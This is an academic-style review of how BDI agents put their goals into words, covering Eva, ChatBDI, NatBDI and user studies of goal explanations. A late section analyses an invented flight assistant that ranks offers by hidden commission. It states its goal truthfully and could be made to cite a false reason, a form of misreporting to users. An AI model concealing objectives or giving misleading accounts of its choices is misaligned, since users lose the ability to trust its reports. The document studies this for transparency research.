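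Older statistical generators used separate modules to choose and arrange the content, plan the sentences, and produce the words. Neural generators replaced these modules with a single network that learned to map a formal representation of the meaning to an utterance. According to *Can Neural Generators for Dialogue Learn Sentence Planning and Discourse Structuring?* (2018), nobody had yet shown that such a network could faithfully plan sentences and link statements, for example by attaching a justification to a recommendation. Language models now write fluently, which makes wrong content harder to notice.

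In Eva, a formula-driven generator first produces a correct but stiff sentence, which Cohen and Galescu call "canonical" or, affectionately, "clunky". Crowd workers or a language model then rephrase it, but they may lack context from the conversation. If the conversation has mentioned both the user's mother and her daughter, the "she" in "whether she is eligible" could refer to either, and a model given only the stiff sentence cannot determine whether a pronoun would be clear. Cohen and Galescu acknowledge that paraphrasing does not solve such problems.

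The stiff sentences also help Eva understand its users. Developers generate them from formulas, collect paraphrases of them, and train a parser on the pairs of paraphrase and formula. The parser, which is based on the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa, learns to turn an ordinary sentence into a formula that contains its content and literal speech act. Eva's plan recognition handles hidden requests. The formulas can also express actions that the user does not want, as in "please don't cancel my insurance". To add another language, developers need relatively few human paraphrases in it.

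### How wording changes a goal

English does not quite fit the formulas even before anyone paraphrases them. Cohen and Galescu define `knowif` through belief:

    knowif(X, P) = bel(X, P) ∨ bel(X, ¬P)

Eva reaches its goal as soon as it believes that the user is eligible or that she is not, even if it is wrong. "I need to determine whether you are eligible" suggests that the goal requires a correct answer. Cohen and Galescu use "know" for Eva's belief, although that word also implies a correct answer, because English has no convenient way to say "believes if".

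Everyday wording can also leave out probabilities. Eva attaches a probability to every belief, goal and intention, including those it attributes to the user. If it gave a probability of 0.65 to the user wanting a vaccination, it would not ask her to confirm this. A template with no place for the number would then produce "you want to be vaccinated", as if she had said so. A developer could add "I think" when the probability is below some threshold.

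Paraphrasing can do more damage. In the following invented examples, each sentence in the last column sounds natural but expresses a different goal:

| Stored goal | Stiff sentence | Altered paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Know whether the user is eligible | "I need to determine whether you are eligible." | "I need to confirm that you're eligible." |
| The user is vaccinated, relative to her wanting it | "I want you to be vaccinated because you want to be." | "I want you to get vaccinated." |
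| Know which date the user wants | "I need to know which date you want." | "I need you to pick a date." |

The first paraphrase implies that Eva expects the answer to be yes. The second omits the condition under which Eva would drop the goal, so a system that is only helping the user appears to be persuading them. The third turns a goal about Eva's knowledge into a demand on the user, although Eva could learn the date from someone else.

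A developer can check for such changes in paraphrases that crowd workers wrote in advance. If a language model paraphrases during the conversation, the user may be the first person to read the sentence, and she can't compare it with the stiff original.

### ChatBDI

*ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) uses a language model to translate in both directions between the agent's language and everyday language. It works even with Jason agents whose programmers never planned for them to talk to people. The paper sums up the approach as "think BDI, talk LLM", meaning that the agent decides what to communicate and the language model is used to word it.

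Jason agents already send one another messages in a format called KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. Each message names a sender, a receiver, a speech act and some content. These are the speech acts that matter most here:

| Speech act | What the sender wants |
|---|---|
| `tell` | The receiver should believe the content |
| `achieve` | The receiver should bring the content about |
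| `askOne` | An answer from the receiver's beliefs |
| `askHow` | A plan that the receiver has for a given trigger |
| `tellHow` | The receiver should add a plan to its library |

ChatBDI adds an interpreter agent, which first uses `tellHow` to inject new plans into all the other agents. One plan makes an agent send its vocabulary, which consists of its beliefs, the triggers of its plans and the beliefs in those plans' context conditions. Another makes it send its plan library, and a third handles messages it cannot process. Agents can accept these plans while they are running, so nobody has to edit their code. Gatti and colleagues added ChatBDI to Jason's domestic robot example without changing the agents' programs, but they had to change how the agents connected to their environment. In another example, where a user asks an agent to have a house built, they wrote two extra plans for the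 agent by hand. They warn that injecting plans could be a security risk and recommend that a system's owners approve it first.

Suppose a user named Giacomo tells an agent named Maria that there is a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December. The interpreter asks Maria for her vocabulary. A small neural network converts Giacomo's sentence and each item of the vocabulary into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. The interpreter looks for the item closest to the sentence. If none is close enough, it tells Giacomo that it has not understood. Here the closest item might be an earlier bid that Maria knows about:

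    bid(flight, april, 11, london, madrid, 320)

The language model classifies the speech act and concludes that Giacomo is giving information. It then uses the earlier bid as a pattern for the new content, and the interpreter sends Maria

    tell   bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)

Maria receives the message as if it came from another agent. In a test auction, a human bidder won with his second bid, and the auctioneer treated him exactly like the software bidders.

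An agent's message to a person needs fewer steps because it already names its speech act. The interpreter prompts the language model to write the message as a sentence, then shows that sentence to the user.

### The tests

Gatti and colleagues tested the translation from English to KQML on sentences from ten subjects, including banking, cooking and the domestic robot. The counts they list for each subject add up to 229 sentences.

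| Task | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the right item in the vocabulary | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Classify the speech act | 63.6% | Over 90% |
| Write exactly the right content | 25.2% | 45% |
| Get both speech act and content right | 17.5% | Not given |

The averages include weak models that a developer would not choose, and they come from repeated runs. The matching figure, for instance, covers 3,435 sentences, which is 15 times 229. All the models were small enough to run on a laptop, and larger ones would probably do better. Content was also scored strictly, so a misplaced capital letter or quotation mark made an answer wrong. Gatti and colleagues think ordinary text processing could repair many of these answers, but they also found subtler errors that would be hard to detect.

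In another respect, the test was easier than actual use, because the vocabulary items given to the language model for the content task already had the right predicate, such as `bid`. In practice, the interpreter would have to find the predicate first, and would sometimes pick the wrong one.

Mistakes about the speech act can be serious even when the content is right. Many of the errors involved questions that people had phrased as statements or commands. If the owner of the domestic robot says "Tell me whether there is beer in the fridge", a model may classify the sentence as `tell` because it contains that word. The robot would then add the belief that there is beer in the fridge. When the owner next asked for a beer, the robot might go to an empty fridge instead of ordering more. It could truthfully explain that it believed there was beer, but the owner would not know that his question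 had caused the belief.

The test also leaves out `achieve`, the speech act that gives an agent a goal. The set-up lists `tell`, `askOne` and `askAll` (a question that requests every answer), so the published accuracies do not show how often a request such as "Bring me a beer" would become the right goal.

### From the agent back to the user

None of these figures measures how well ChatBDI translates an agent's messages into English, as it would have to for an agent to state its goals. Gatti and colleagues consider this easier than the reverse, and it probably is, because the language model does not have to infer the speech act or produce exact code. But in a table comparing kinds of conversational partner, they note that an agent's intent "may be distorted" when a language model speaks for it. They call the table's judgements heuristic, so it does not show how often this happens.

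The user also has less protection from mistranslation than the agent. The interpreter rejects a user's sentence if it is too far from the vocabulary, and an injected plan lets an agent report a message it cannot process. The published procedure for replies has no corresponding check, so whatever sentence the language model writes appears in the chat. The shorter ChatBDI paper warns that translations in either direction may be wrong and calls for fail-safe mechanisms.

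Even an easy translation depends on the names a programmer chose. Gatti and colleagues note that the symbols in agents' messages usually have a meaning in ordinary language. But a language model translating `over_limit(owner)` would need to see a separate rule, which counts beers, to know what kind of limit this is. If the prompt did not include that rule, the model might write that the owner had exceeded a spending limit. A misleading goal name would cause similar trouble. A fluent English translation would describe the agent that buys a newspaper under the goal `quench_thirst` as getting itself a drink.

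As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of how often a language model preserves a BDI agent's goal when it puts the goal into words. Researchers could show people a generated sentence and ask which of several goals it expresses, including some that are only slightly wrong, such as confirming eligibility instead of finding out about it. It would take less work to have a program translate each sentence back into a formula and compare that with the original goal. But if the translator were as unreliable as ChatBDI's, researchers couldn't tell whether a mismatch came from generating the sentence or translating it back.

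ChatBDI also has no ready way to ask an agent for its current goals. The injected plans collect beliefs, triggers and the plan library, but not intentions. A user can ask the domestic robot about `has(owner,beer)`, and the interpreter then requests the plans for that trigger and has the language model describe them. Applied to the sketch of the robot given earlier, the description might be:

> If there is beer in the fridge and you are not over the limit, the robot fetches one. If the fridge is empty, it orders more. If you are over the limit, it apologizes.

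This description explains how the robot handles requests for beer, but not why it refused one this evening. The owner might work that out if he knew which conditions held at the time. The description includes no log of what happened and no higher goal, and it covers recipes that the robot may never have used. The language model might also read "Health rules" in the text of the apology and add that the robot wants to protect the owner's health, which is not one of the robot's goals.

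A readable description of plans and messages is still useful to a programmer. Gatti and colleagues recommend ChatBDI as a more intuitive way to follow agents' conversations than Jason's own message viewer. This claim is more modest and better supported than the claim that ChatBDI explains the agents' decisions.

### Giving up generality for control

A language model has fewer chances to make a mistake when it can choose from only a few messages. In 2025, Laurent Frering, Gerald Steinbauer-Wagner and Andreas Holzinger published a system for human-robot interaction that joins Jason to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. According to Gatti and colleagues, GPT-4o interprets the user's commands and the BDI agent reasons in a form that people can verify. They add that the system translates sentences into only one command, `goto(X,Y)`, and relies on a prompt written for that robot.

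When GPT-4o has only one command available, it can still fail to recognize a request or send the robot to the wrong place, but it cannot confuse fetching something with ordering it. Developers must extend the prompt for anything else the robot is to do. Gatti and colleagues concede that the hospital-bed assistant's approach is more reliable than theirs within its own subject, but its developers also had to do extra work, supplying Dialogflow with training examples that fit the agents' programs.

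Their comparison with Frering's system covers only commands to the robot. A small set of permitted messages could also work for what the robot says about its goals. A robot with six possible goals could state them using six sentences that a person had checked, and use a language model only for the rest of the conversation.

### Goals that are already sentences

Translation would be unnecessary if the agent stored its goals in English to begin with. Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, present an architecture of this kind, called NatBDI. Its beliefs, goals and plans are all sentences. A plan in its format might read:

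    IF your task is to melt ice
    CONSIDERING you are in the kitchen AND you see a stove
    THEN:
    PLAN TO get the metal pot,
    put the ice in the metal pot,
    put the metal pot on the stove,
    turn on the stove

The parts correspond to the trigger, context condition and body of an AgentSpeak plan. "PLAN TO" marks a subgoal, which the agent keeps on a stack. To state what it was doing and why, the agent would need to change little more than the pronouns, as in "I am getting the metal pot because my task is to melt ice."

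The difficulty now is deciding when a plan applies. An AgentSpeak interpreter checks a context condition by matching symbols, but the condition "you are in the kitchen" doesn't exactly match the belief "this room is called the kitchen". NatBDI therefore uses a neural network for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A plan is usable if each of its conditions follows from a single belief. NatBDI treats any other condition as false, including one that follows only from two beliefs taken together.

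Ichida and colleagues tested the agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. They compared three inference networks on two tasks, giving the agent the same plans each time. The scores are out of 1:

| Inference network | Finding a non-living thing | Melting a substance |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (22 million parameters) | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| BERT (110 million) | 0.84 | 0.33 |
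| RoBERTa (355 million) | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The melting scores come from only nine versions of that task and the other scores from 75, but the ranking is the same in both. A wrong inference could make the agent choose an irrelevant plan or stop because it found none. An agent using MiniLM would have stated the same goals in the same words as one using RoBERTa, but pursued them considerably less well. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, note more generally that natural language brings back the ambiguity that formal agent languages were meant to prevent. In NatBDI, the stated sentence can match the stored one exactly even when the inference network draws different conclusions from it than the user would.

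Ichida and colleagues argue that beliefs written as sentences make it easier for people to examine the agent's state of mind. Their experiments measure task performance, so they do not test this claim. The agent also replaces its old beliefs with a new description of its surroundings after each action, so without a log it could not explain an earlier choice.

When no written plan applies, NatBDI chooses actions one at a time, using a policy trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). In the melting task, even with all 13 plans available, this policy chose about 17 of the agent's 38 actions on average, and these added nothing to the score. During any of them, NatBDI could have quoted its task word for word, but it would have had no written plan from which to explain how the action was supposed to help.

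## What users gain from hearing a goal

NatBDI can repeat its task word for word, but a user who has just set that task learns nothing from hearing it. Since 2010 researchers have studied how people respond to such explanations, mostly by having them read scenarios and rate what an agent might say. The results seem to conflict on whether people want to hear goals at all. Most of the studies also measure whether people like an explanation, which does not show whether it helps them understand the agent or predict what it will do.

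### A survey in which goals scored badly

The kitchen robot's algorithms grew out of an online survey that Wang and colleagues conducted with 33 volunteers from several academic institutions, 70% of them aged 25 to 34. Participants saw a picture of a kitchen with a robot in it and read up to six short scenarios, each describing a household task and something unexpected that the robot did. They rated how surprised they were, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six explanations from 1 to 5:

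| What the explanation contained | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The unexpected action | 1.53 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| The key factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | 3.34 |

Explanations that named the high-level goal scored hardly better than those that named the action participants had just read about. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people want to hear the intention behind the confusing action, along with the circumstances that led to it. When the robot goes to the dishwasher before fetching the cups, that intention is to open the door. The low score therefore applies to a remote goal stated on its own, and doesn't show that participants had no interest in aims.

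Surprise strongly predicted whether people wanted an explanation. Each extra point on the five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). If the analysis used the ratings unchanged, the published model implies a 42% chance that a person who is not surprised at all wants an explanation. The chance rises to 71% at the second point on the scale and 89% at the third. A robot that explained only surprising actions would then leave a fair number of unsurprised people without an explanation they wanted.

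The true interval for these figures is probably wider, because 33 participants gave the 120 responses and the published model does not account for which participant gave each one. The participants also did not watch a robot during the survey, and a person may be more or less surprised by a sentence about a dishwasher than by a machine driving past the cups in her own kitchen.

### Earlier studies that favoured goals

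Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) asked 20 people which of four explanations of a virtual firefighter's actions they found most useful. People often chose explanations that gave a goal, and hardly anyone chose the one that named the firefighter's next step. When the firefighter had picked one of several alternatives, people preferred an explanation that gave a belief.

In the same year, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues tested explanations of an agent making pancakes (*User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*). They divided 30 people into three groups of ten. For each of 11 actions, one group read the goal directly above the action, another read the belief that made it possible, and the third read the goal or action that came next. The goal directly above scored slightly better on average, but the best explanation varied with the action, and for at least three actions it was the next goal.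 Participants also built their own explanations from parts of the goal tree, and every action seemed to need at least one part in addition to the goal.

In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) asked 19 adults and 19 children to choose between explanations that gave a goal and explanations that gave a belief. The explanations came from a health assistant helping a fictional child with type 1 diabetes. Both groups preferred goals, the adults more strongly.

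Each explanation in these studies gave a single reason, but Winikoff and Sidorenko later tested combinations. They asked 74 respondents to imagine that a phone assistant unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket home, although they usually walk or cycle. The respondents ranked five explanations made up of beliefs, goals, valuings (here, a preference for one option over another) and links to the next action. Valuings had the largest effect. By the main estimate, including one multiplied the odds of a better ranking by about 11, although directly comparing the explanation that had beliefs and valuings with the one that had only beliefs gives a factor nearer 5. Including beliefs multiplied the odds by about 2.3 and including goals by about 1.7, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant. Links lowered the odds by more than two thirds, but only the longest explanation contained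 one, so its length may have put people off.

The largest of these surveys compared explanations that gave a goal, a belief or both. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations*, analysed responses from 468 people in the UK. Each person read 28 actions of a household robot, each with one explanation, and rated the explanation's usefulness from 1 to 7. One explanation was that the robot prepared a meal because it was close to a usual mealtime. Seven explanations gave a belief, seven a goal, seven both, and seven only restated the action, so a person's total for each type could range from 7 to 49. The median total was 42 for a goal and belief together, 38 for a belief, 36 for a goal and 20 for a restated action.

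Beliefs and goals did not differ significantly on these totals. Beliefs scored significantly higher only after the researchers subtracted each person's score for restated actions. But subtracting the same number from both scores cannot change which one a person rated higher, so this second result adds little. The advantage of combining beliefs and goals is much clearer, and it agrees with what Broekens and colleagues' participants did when they wrote their own explanations.

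### Whether the results conflict

The studies used different scales, but their results can be roughly converted to a common scale from 0 (the lowest possible rating) to 100 (the highest). The kitchen survey's figures are means, and the UK survey's are medians.

| Explanation | Wang and colleagues | Kopecka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The action alone | 13 | 31 |
| A goal alone | 15 | 69 |
| A belief alone | not tested | 74 |
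| A goal and a belief | not tested | 83 |
| Key contextual factors | 85 | not tested |

The two surveys largely agree on which explanations are best. But stating a goal on its own scored only 2 points higher than restating the action in one survey, and 38 points higher in the other.

One possible reason is that the kitchen participants already knew the goal. In Wang and colleagues' main example, the user has just given the order, and every scenario in the survey described the household task. A robot that named its high-level goal would probably have repeated what the participants had just read. Kopecka and colleagues' participants read that a robot had done something, without being told of any order, so its goal could have been new to them.

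The bus ticket example supports the same conclusion. SAM's stated goal was to allow the user to catch the bus, which anyone could guess from the ticket. Adding this goal to an explanation made of beliefs did not significantly improve its ranking. In the valuing, SAM said that the bus was faster than walking and that it thought speed mattered most to the user. Getting her home quickly is also an objective in the broad sense, and she could not have worked it out from the ticket. People may therefore prefer valuings partly because they convey an objective that is not obvious.

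Kaptein and colleagues' result fits this idea but hardly tests it. The children in their study had diabetes, so a belief about the illness may have told them little they did not already know. But they may equally have known why a diabetic child needs to do certain things, in which case the goals should have been just as uninformative.

The low score in the kitchen can also be explained in other ways. The goal in that survey was too general to explain a particular action. It also didn't address the puzzling part, which was the order of the actions. Fetching the cups first and opening the dishwasher first would both serve the goal of loading the dishwasher, so the goal cannot explain the order, even to someone who has only just walked in.

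A fairly simple experiment could separate these accounts. One group would read that the user gave the command, a second would read only what the robot did, and both would rate the same sentences. If people dislike hearing a goal they already know, the second group should rate the goal much higher than the first. If they dislike it because it does not explain the order of the actions, both groups should rate it low. None of the studies described here made this comparison, so although their results look compatible, the role of the user's prior knowledge remains a plausible guess.

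The guess supports Cohen and Galescu's rule that Eva should name a goal the user does not yet know about. But none of the surveys includes a case like Eva's question about age, where the user knows the main goal and asks about a subgoal the system formed on its own.

### Trust and compliance

A more recent survey, reported in Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), included a group that received no explanations, so it could test whether explaining helps at all. The survey described a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group read full explanations of why the system had acted. Another read contrastive explanations, which give only the reasons for doing one thing instead of a particular alternative. The third read only what the system did.

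Contrastive explanations leave out any goal that both the action and its alternative would have served. In Winikoff's example, an agent gets coffee in the kitchen using its own staff card. The full explanation for fetching the card has six parts, including the goal of getting kitchen coffee. The answer to "why your own card and not a colleague's?" has two parts: the agent's own card was available, and the agent preferred to use it. This answer omits the goal because either card would have led to kitchen coffee.

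Trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones for both systems. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.33 with none, while median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.5. With full explanations, the medians were 3.0 and 3.17, but the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which system. The differences between explaining and not explaining were not statistically significant. In two of the six scenarios, however, people who read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none.

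Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. Leaving out goals that people take for granted may have helped, but the contrastive explanations also left out many beliefs and preferences, so the survey cannot show which omission mattered.

People did not consistently prefer the explanations that produced more trust. In direct comparisons, they favoured the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they favoured the full explanation, the contrastive one covered why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which someone who had never thought of throwing it might have wanted to know.

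Higher trust is a benefit only if the system deserves it. Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so an explanation that only raised trust would have scored as well as one that helped people judge the system. Testing for warranted trust would require a system that sometimes makes mistakes, to see whether its explanations lower people's trust at the right times. The final sample of 104 was also somewhat unusual, because Winikoff had excluded 27 of the 131 people who passed the attention checks. Those 27 had given answers that did not match across two sets of questions about trust.

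Kaptein's dissertation, *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, includes evidence from actual use. For about three months, 48 children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes used a health-support system that suggested tasks to them. Some suggestions came with a belief or goal, and others with an emotional version of one, such as that the system would be happy if the child did something. The only significant effect was that children who received explanations followed the suggestions less often.

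Kaptein and his colleagues suggested that a child who learned what a task was meant to teach might skip it because he thought he already knew it. If so, hearing the goal helped him decide what to do, even though a designer who wanted the children to do the tasks would count the lower compliance as a failure. The drop in compliance was one significant result among several tests, and the reason for it is speculation, so it supports measuring what children learn from an explanation more than it supports withholding one.

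Abdulrahman, Richards and Bilgin studied a virtual advisor whose explanations can refer to the user's beliefs and goals. Related work with 91 participants, mostly students under 20, measured whether they intended to follow advice on managing stress. An advisor can succeed by that measure without telling people anything about its own objectives.

### Working with an agent

Explanations have a more practical use when a person and an agent share a task, because each must adapt to what the other does. *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) discusses explanation as an aid to this coordination. Experiments on joint tasks can measure whether explanations improve the work, which ratings of a written sentence cannot do.

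Chiou and colleagues ran one such experiment in 2022, using a virtual search-and-rescue task. They compared a robot that always explained itself, one that explained itself when asked and one that never did. According to Wang and colleagues, the experiment showed that well-timed explanations improve a team's performance. This is better evidence of a practical benefit than a high usefulness rating, but the experiment concerned when to explain and did not isolate the effect of stating a goal.

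Letting people choose which explanations they see may reduce their workload without improving their performance. *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a workshop volume, summarizes an experiment by Vered and colleagues on monitoring an intelligent agent. The agent could show what it had perceived, what it inferred from that, and what it expected to happen. Some participants had to go through this information in a fixed order, while others chose what to see. Those who chose performed equally well, reported a lower workload and trusted the agent more. Because they performed no better, it is hard to say whether their extra trust was justified.

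### Liking an explanation and predicting an agent

Sado and colleagues describe a study in which Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped people predict what a system would do, and found that the explanations people considered good did not necessarily help. The study used machine-learning classifiers, so its result may not apply to BDI agents, but it is a reason not to treat the ratings in the surveys as evidence of understanding.

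When Winikoff asked people whether they understood the systems, contrastive explanations produced higher ratings than full ones in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04). With six tests, that result could easily be chance. The ratings were also people's own judgements, and a person can be confident that she understands a robot and still be wrong about what it will do next. Winikoff cites a study of automated driving by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did help people assign accountability for a collision or near miss.

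None of the studies of BDI explanations described here had participants predict the agent's next action. The kitchen robot shows why this matters for goals. Suppose that one person hears only that the robot wants to load the cups, and another hears only that the dishwasher is closed and the robot cannot open it while holding anything. Both then answer two questions:

| Question | Explanation that helps |
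|---|---|
| Where will the robot go first if the dishwasher is already open? | The closed door and full hands |
| What will it do if it drops a cup on the way? | The goal of loading the cups |

The second person can answer the first question, because the reason for going to the dishwasher first no longer applies. Knowing the goal does not help with that question, since the goal is the same whether the door is open or closed. For the second question, the goal suggests that the robot will pick up the cup and carry on, provided that it keeps its goals when a plan fails. Someone who heard only about the door would have less basis for predicting this. An explanation that scored 1.59 for usefulness might therefore help people predict how a robot will respond to setbacks, which Wang and colleagues did not ask about in their questionnaire.

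### Goals that users might object to

Perhaps the most important reason to ask an agent about its goals is to find out whether it has one that the user would not accept. Kopecka and colleagues came closest to studying this. Before collecting data, they predicted that people who disliked the robot or were anxious about it would favour goal explanations, because these would let them check for harmful goals.

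The results did not support this. Anxiety did not significantly affect how useful people found any type of explanation. When Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's score for restated actions, more anxious people had lower scores for goals, beliefs and the combination of both. They suggest that anxious people may not want to engage with a robot's reasoning. However, most of the drop came from the subtraction, because more anxious people tended to rate restated actions higher but rated goals almost the same as less anxious people did.

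The survey gave these participants little to be suspicious of, because the robot's ultimate goal was to meet the user's need and all its other goals served that one. The other studies also used harmless goals, such as making pancakes, looking after a child's health and getting someone home. Participants who expected to look for a harmful goal had none to find, so the survey cannot show whether they would have valued being told about one.

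The bus assistant would be easy to adapt for such a test. Researchers could tell some participants that SAM bought the ticket because the bus was the quickest way home, and others that it wanted to earn a commission from the bus company. They would then ask both groups what SAM would do if a bicycle was available and cycling was faster. Participants who understood the commission should expect SAM to buy another bus ticket, and should trust its travel advice less. They might well give the explanation a low rating for acceptability, even though it contained the information they needed.

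## When the stated goal is not the whole objective

A travel assistant that earned a commission could truthfully list all its goals without mentioning the commission if its programmers had never stored it as a goal. A system with explicit goals can also withhold something it has stored, state a goal it does not have, or drop a goal after announcing it. Its records can reveal some of this, but users can rarely read them.

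### A purpose outside the goal tree

Take an invented example. A travel company runs an assistant that finds flights for its customers. Three airlines fly from Leeds to Lisbon, and the assistant has a plan for offering each of them:

    +!has_flight(user) : seat(aldair)     <- offer(aldair).
    +!has_flight(user) : seat(brightjet)  <- offer(brightjet).
    +!has_flight(user) : seat(coralwing)  <- offer(coralwing).

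| Airline | Fare | Commission to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Aldair | £210 | £21 |
| Brightjet | £165 | £12 |
| Coralwing | £150 | £4 |

All three flights have seats available, so all three plans are usable. The selection function takes the first usable plan in the file, and the programmer has sorted the plans by commission. The assistant therefore offers the user the Aldair flight, which costs £60 more than the cheapest.

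If the user asks the assistant what it is trying to do, it answers, "I am trying to find you a flight to Lisbon." This answer is faithful because the program stores this goal, the goal triggered the plan, the words match the goal, and the user understands them. But the answer would have been just as true if the assistant had offered either of the other flights. It offered the Aldair flight first because of the order of its plans, and it has no goal that concerns money.

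If the user asks "Why Aldair?", the assistant answers with its belief that Aldair has a seat, which is also true. If the user asks "Why not Coralwing?", an assistant that followed Dennis and Oren's dialogue rules could reply that its Aldair plan takes precedence, which would reveal the ranking but not the reason for it. The company could also have the assistant cite a preference that played no part in the choice, such as more legroom, and the user could not tell.

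*Conv-BDI*, a framework by Walker, Wagner and colleagues (2025) that extends BDI for conversation, makes purpose a separate component. Developers supply the purpose, and the system's desires follow from it. The researchers compare seven published conversational systems and find an explicit purpose in three. But writing the purpose down would not necessarily reveal the commission. In this framework, the purpose defines which desires are within the system's scope, and "help customers find flights" would do that correctly without saying why the company runs the assistant.

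Cohen and Galescu label each of Eva's actions in advance as benefiting the user, the system or both, which comes a little closer to recording who gains. A similar label on the Aldair booking could show that the system benefits too, but not whether that benefit affected the choice, and the company could leave the label off.

Anyone who can read the plan library can see that Aldair comes first. Three plans can be ordered in six ways, so an order chosen for some unrelated reason would match the order of the commissions one time in six. The same match on several routes would be much stronger evidence that commissions determined the order, unless the airlines that pay more are also better in a way the programmer cared about. If the assistant sorted its plans using a table of commissions, a tester could change the table and see whether the offer changed. But if the programmer sorted them by hand,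 changing a commission would have no effect until someone edited the file, and evidence of the reason would have to come from the programmer or the company's correspondence.

### Holding something back

A system can also leave out something that it has stored. Walker and colleagues illustrate their framework with a hospital assistant that takes a call from a patient, Marco Williams, who wants his test results. The assistant checks his identity, tells him that the results are available, and says that the doctor would like to discuss them with him in person. He asks whether it is something serious. The assistant's records include the following:

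| Component | Content |
|---|---|
| Belief | The results show a serious condition |
| Belief | The patient has been emotionally sensitive before |
| Desire | Make sure the patient is informed |
| Desire | Prevent unnecessary distress |
| Guideline | Give sensitive information only when a human is nearby or involved |
| Intention | Arrange for the doctor to deliver the news |

The assistant replies that the doctor can explain what the results mean, and offers to talk if he feels anxious. He declines, and it books him an appointment for Thursday.

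Nothing the assistant says is false, but Marco could easily conclude that it doesn't know whether the condition is serious. If he asked about its goals, it would face the same problem. If it answered that it wanted the doctor to give him the news in person, or that it wanted to prevent distress, he could guess that the condition is serious. So a system that has to keep a belief confidential may also have to keep some of its goals confidential.

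A list of the assistant's goals would also omit part of the reason for its reply. In this framework, the rule about sensitive information is a guideline that limits how the assistant may pursue its desires, not a desire itself. The beer limit in the domestic robot's program played a similar role.

Even the referral could reveal that a result is serious. If the assistant reads out harmless results over the phone and refers only patients with serious ones to a doctor, patients will soon learn what a referral means. To prevent this, it would have to refer some or all patients with harmless results too.

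The assistant could be more candid by saying that it is not allowed to discuss results over the phone, which would state the guideline without revealing the belief. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002) included a similar refusal in its standard for messages between programs. When one agent asks another whether something is true, the second normally answers according to its beliefs. If it does not know, or is unwilling to say, it sends a refusal. The message is the same in both cases, so the first agent cannot tell from it whether the second has an answer. It can tell that its question has not been answered, which Marco might not notice from the assistant's reply.

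Cohen and Galescu write that Eva can "protect its innermost mental states" from agents it has reason not to trust. This provision protects Eva from a user's influence but does not hide Eva's goals from the user. When a user asks for something, Eva first records that the user wants Eva to believe she has a certain goal. If Eva trusts her, it concludes that she does have the goal and may then adopt it. Otherwise, Eva can stop at the first record, and the request need not affect its own goals.

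Eva's check for conflicting goals is more relevant to withholding. When Eva declines to help a user find out the Coca-Cola recipe, its records show the goal of keeping the recipe from the user, whereas the flight assistant has no goal about commission. However, Eva chooses an explanation based only on what the user already knows, not on what the user is allowed to know. A hospital that used the same rule would need to add a confidentiality check. Otherwise, a patient who asked why he had to come in might hear that the doctor needed to tell him about a serious condition.

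The hospital assistant's records would show that it believed the condition was serious when Marco asked, so ignorance could not explain its reply. A tester could change that belief to a harmless result and repeat the call. If the assistant gave the same reply, it would probably be treating all results alike. If it read out the result, its reply to Marco must have depended on what it believed about his condition. Neither outcome would settle whether the hospital should have let the assistant tell Marco about his condition. Walker and colleagues present the call only as an illustration, so there is no evidence of how patients would understand such a reply.

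### The sincerity condition

Users who cannot inspect a system's records have to rely on its sincerity. FIPA built sincerity into the definitions of its messages. When agent i informs agent j that φ, the definition is

    <i, inform(j, φ)>
      precondition:     Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
      intended effect:  Bⱼφ

Bᵢ means "i believes". Bifⱼφ means that j believes either φ or its negation, and Uifⱼφ means that j is uncertain but thinks one of them is more likely. The first part of the precondition, Bᵢφ, is the sincerity condition, which requires i to believe what it says. The second part stops i from informing j of φ if i thinks j already has a view on it. Whether j comes to believe φ depends on how much j trusts i. The standard notes in a footnote that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but treats such cases as out of scope.

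An agent can use the same message to announce an intention. In FIPA's notation, IᵢDone(a) means that i intends action a to be done. If i informs j of this, the sincerity condition becomes BᵢIᵢDone(a), which means that i believes it has the intention. FIPA's logic also assumes that agents are always right about their own mental attitudes, so

    BᵢIᵢDone(a)  ⇔  IᵢDone(a)

An agent announces an intention sincerely exactly when it has that intention. The flight assistant does intend to find the user a flight, so it is sincere when it says so, even if it does not mention everything else that affects its choice.

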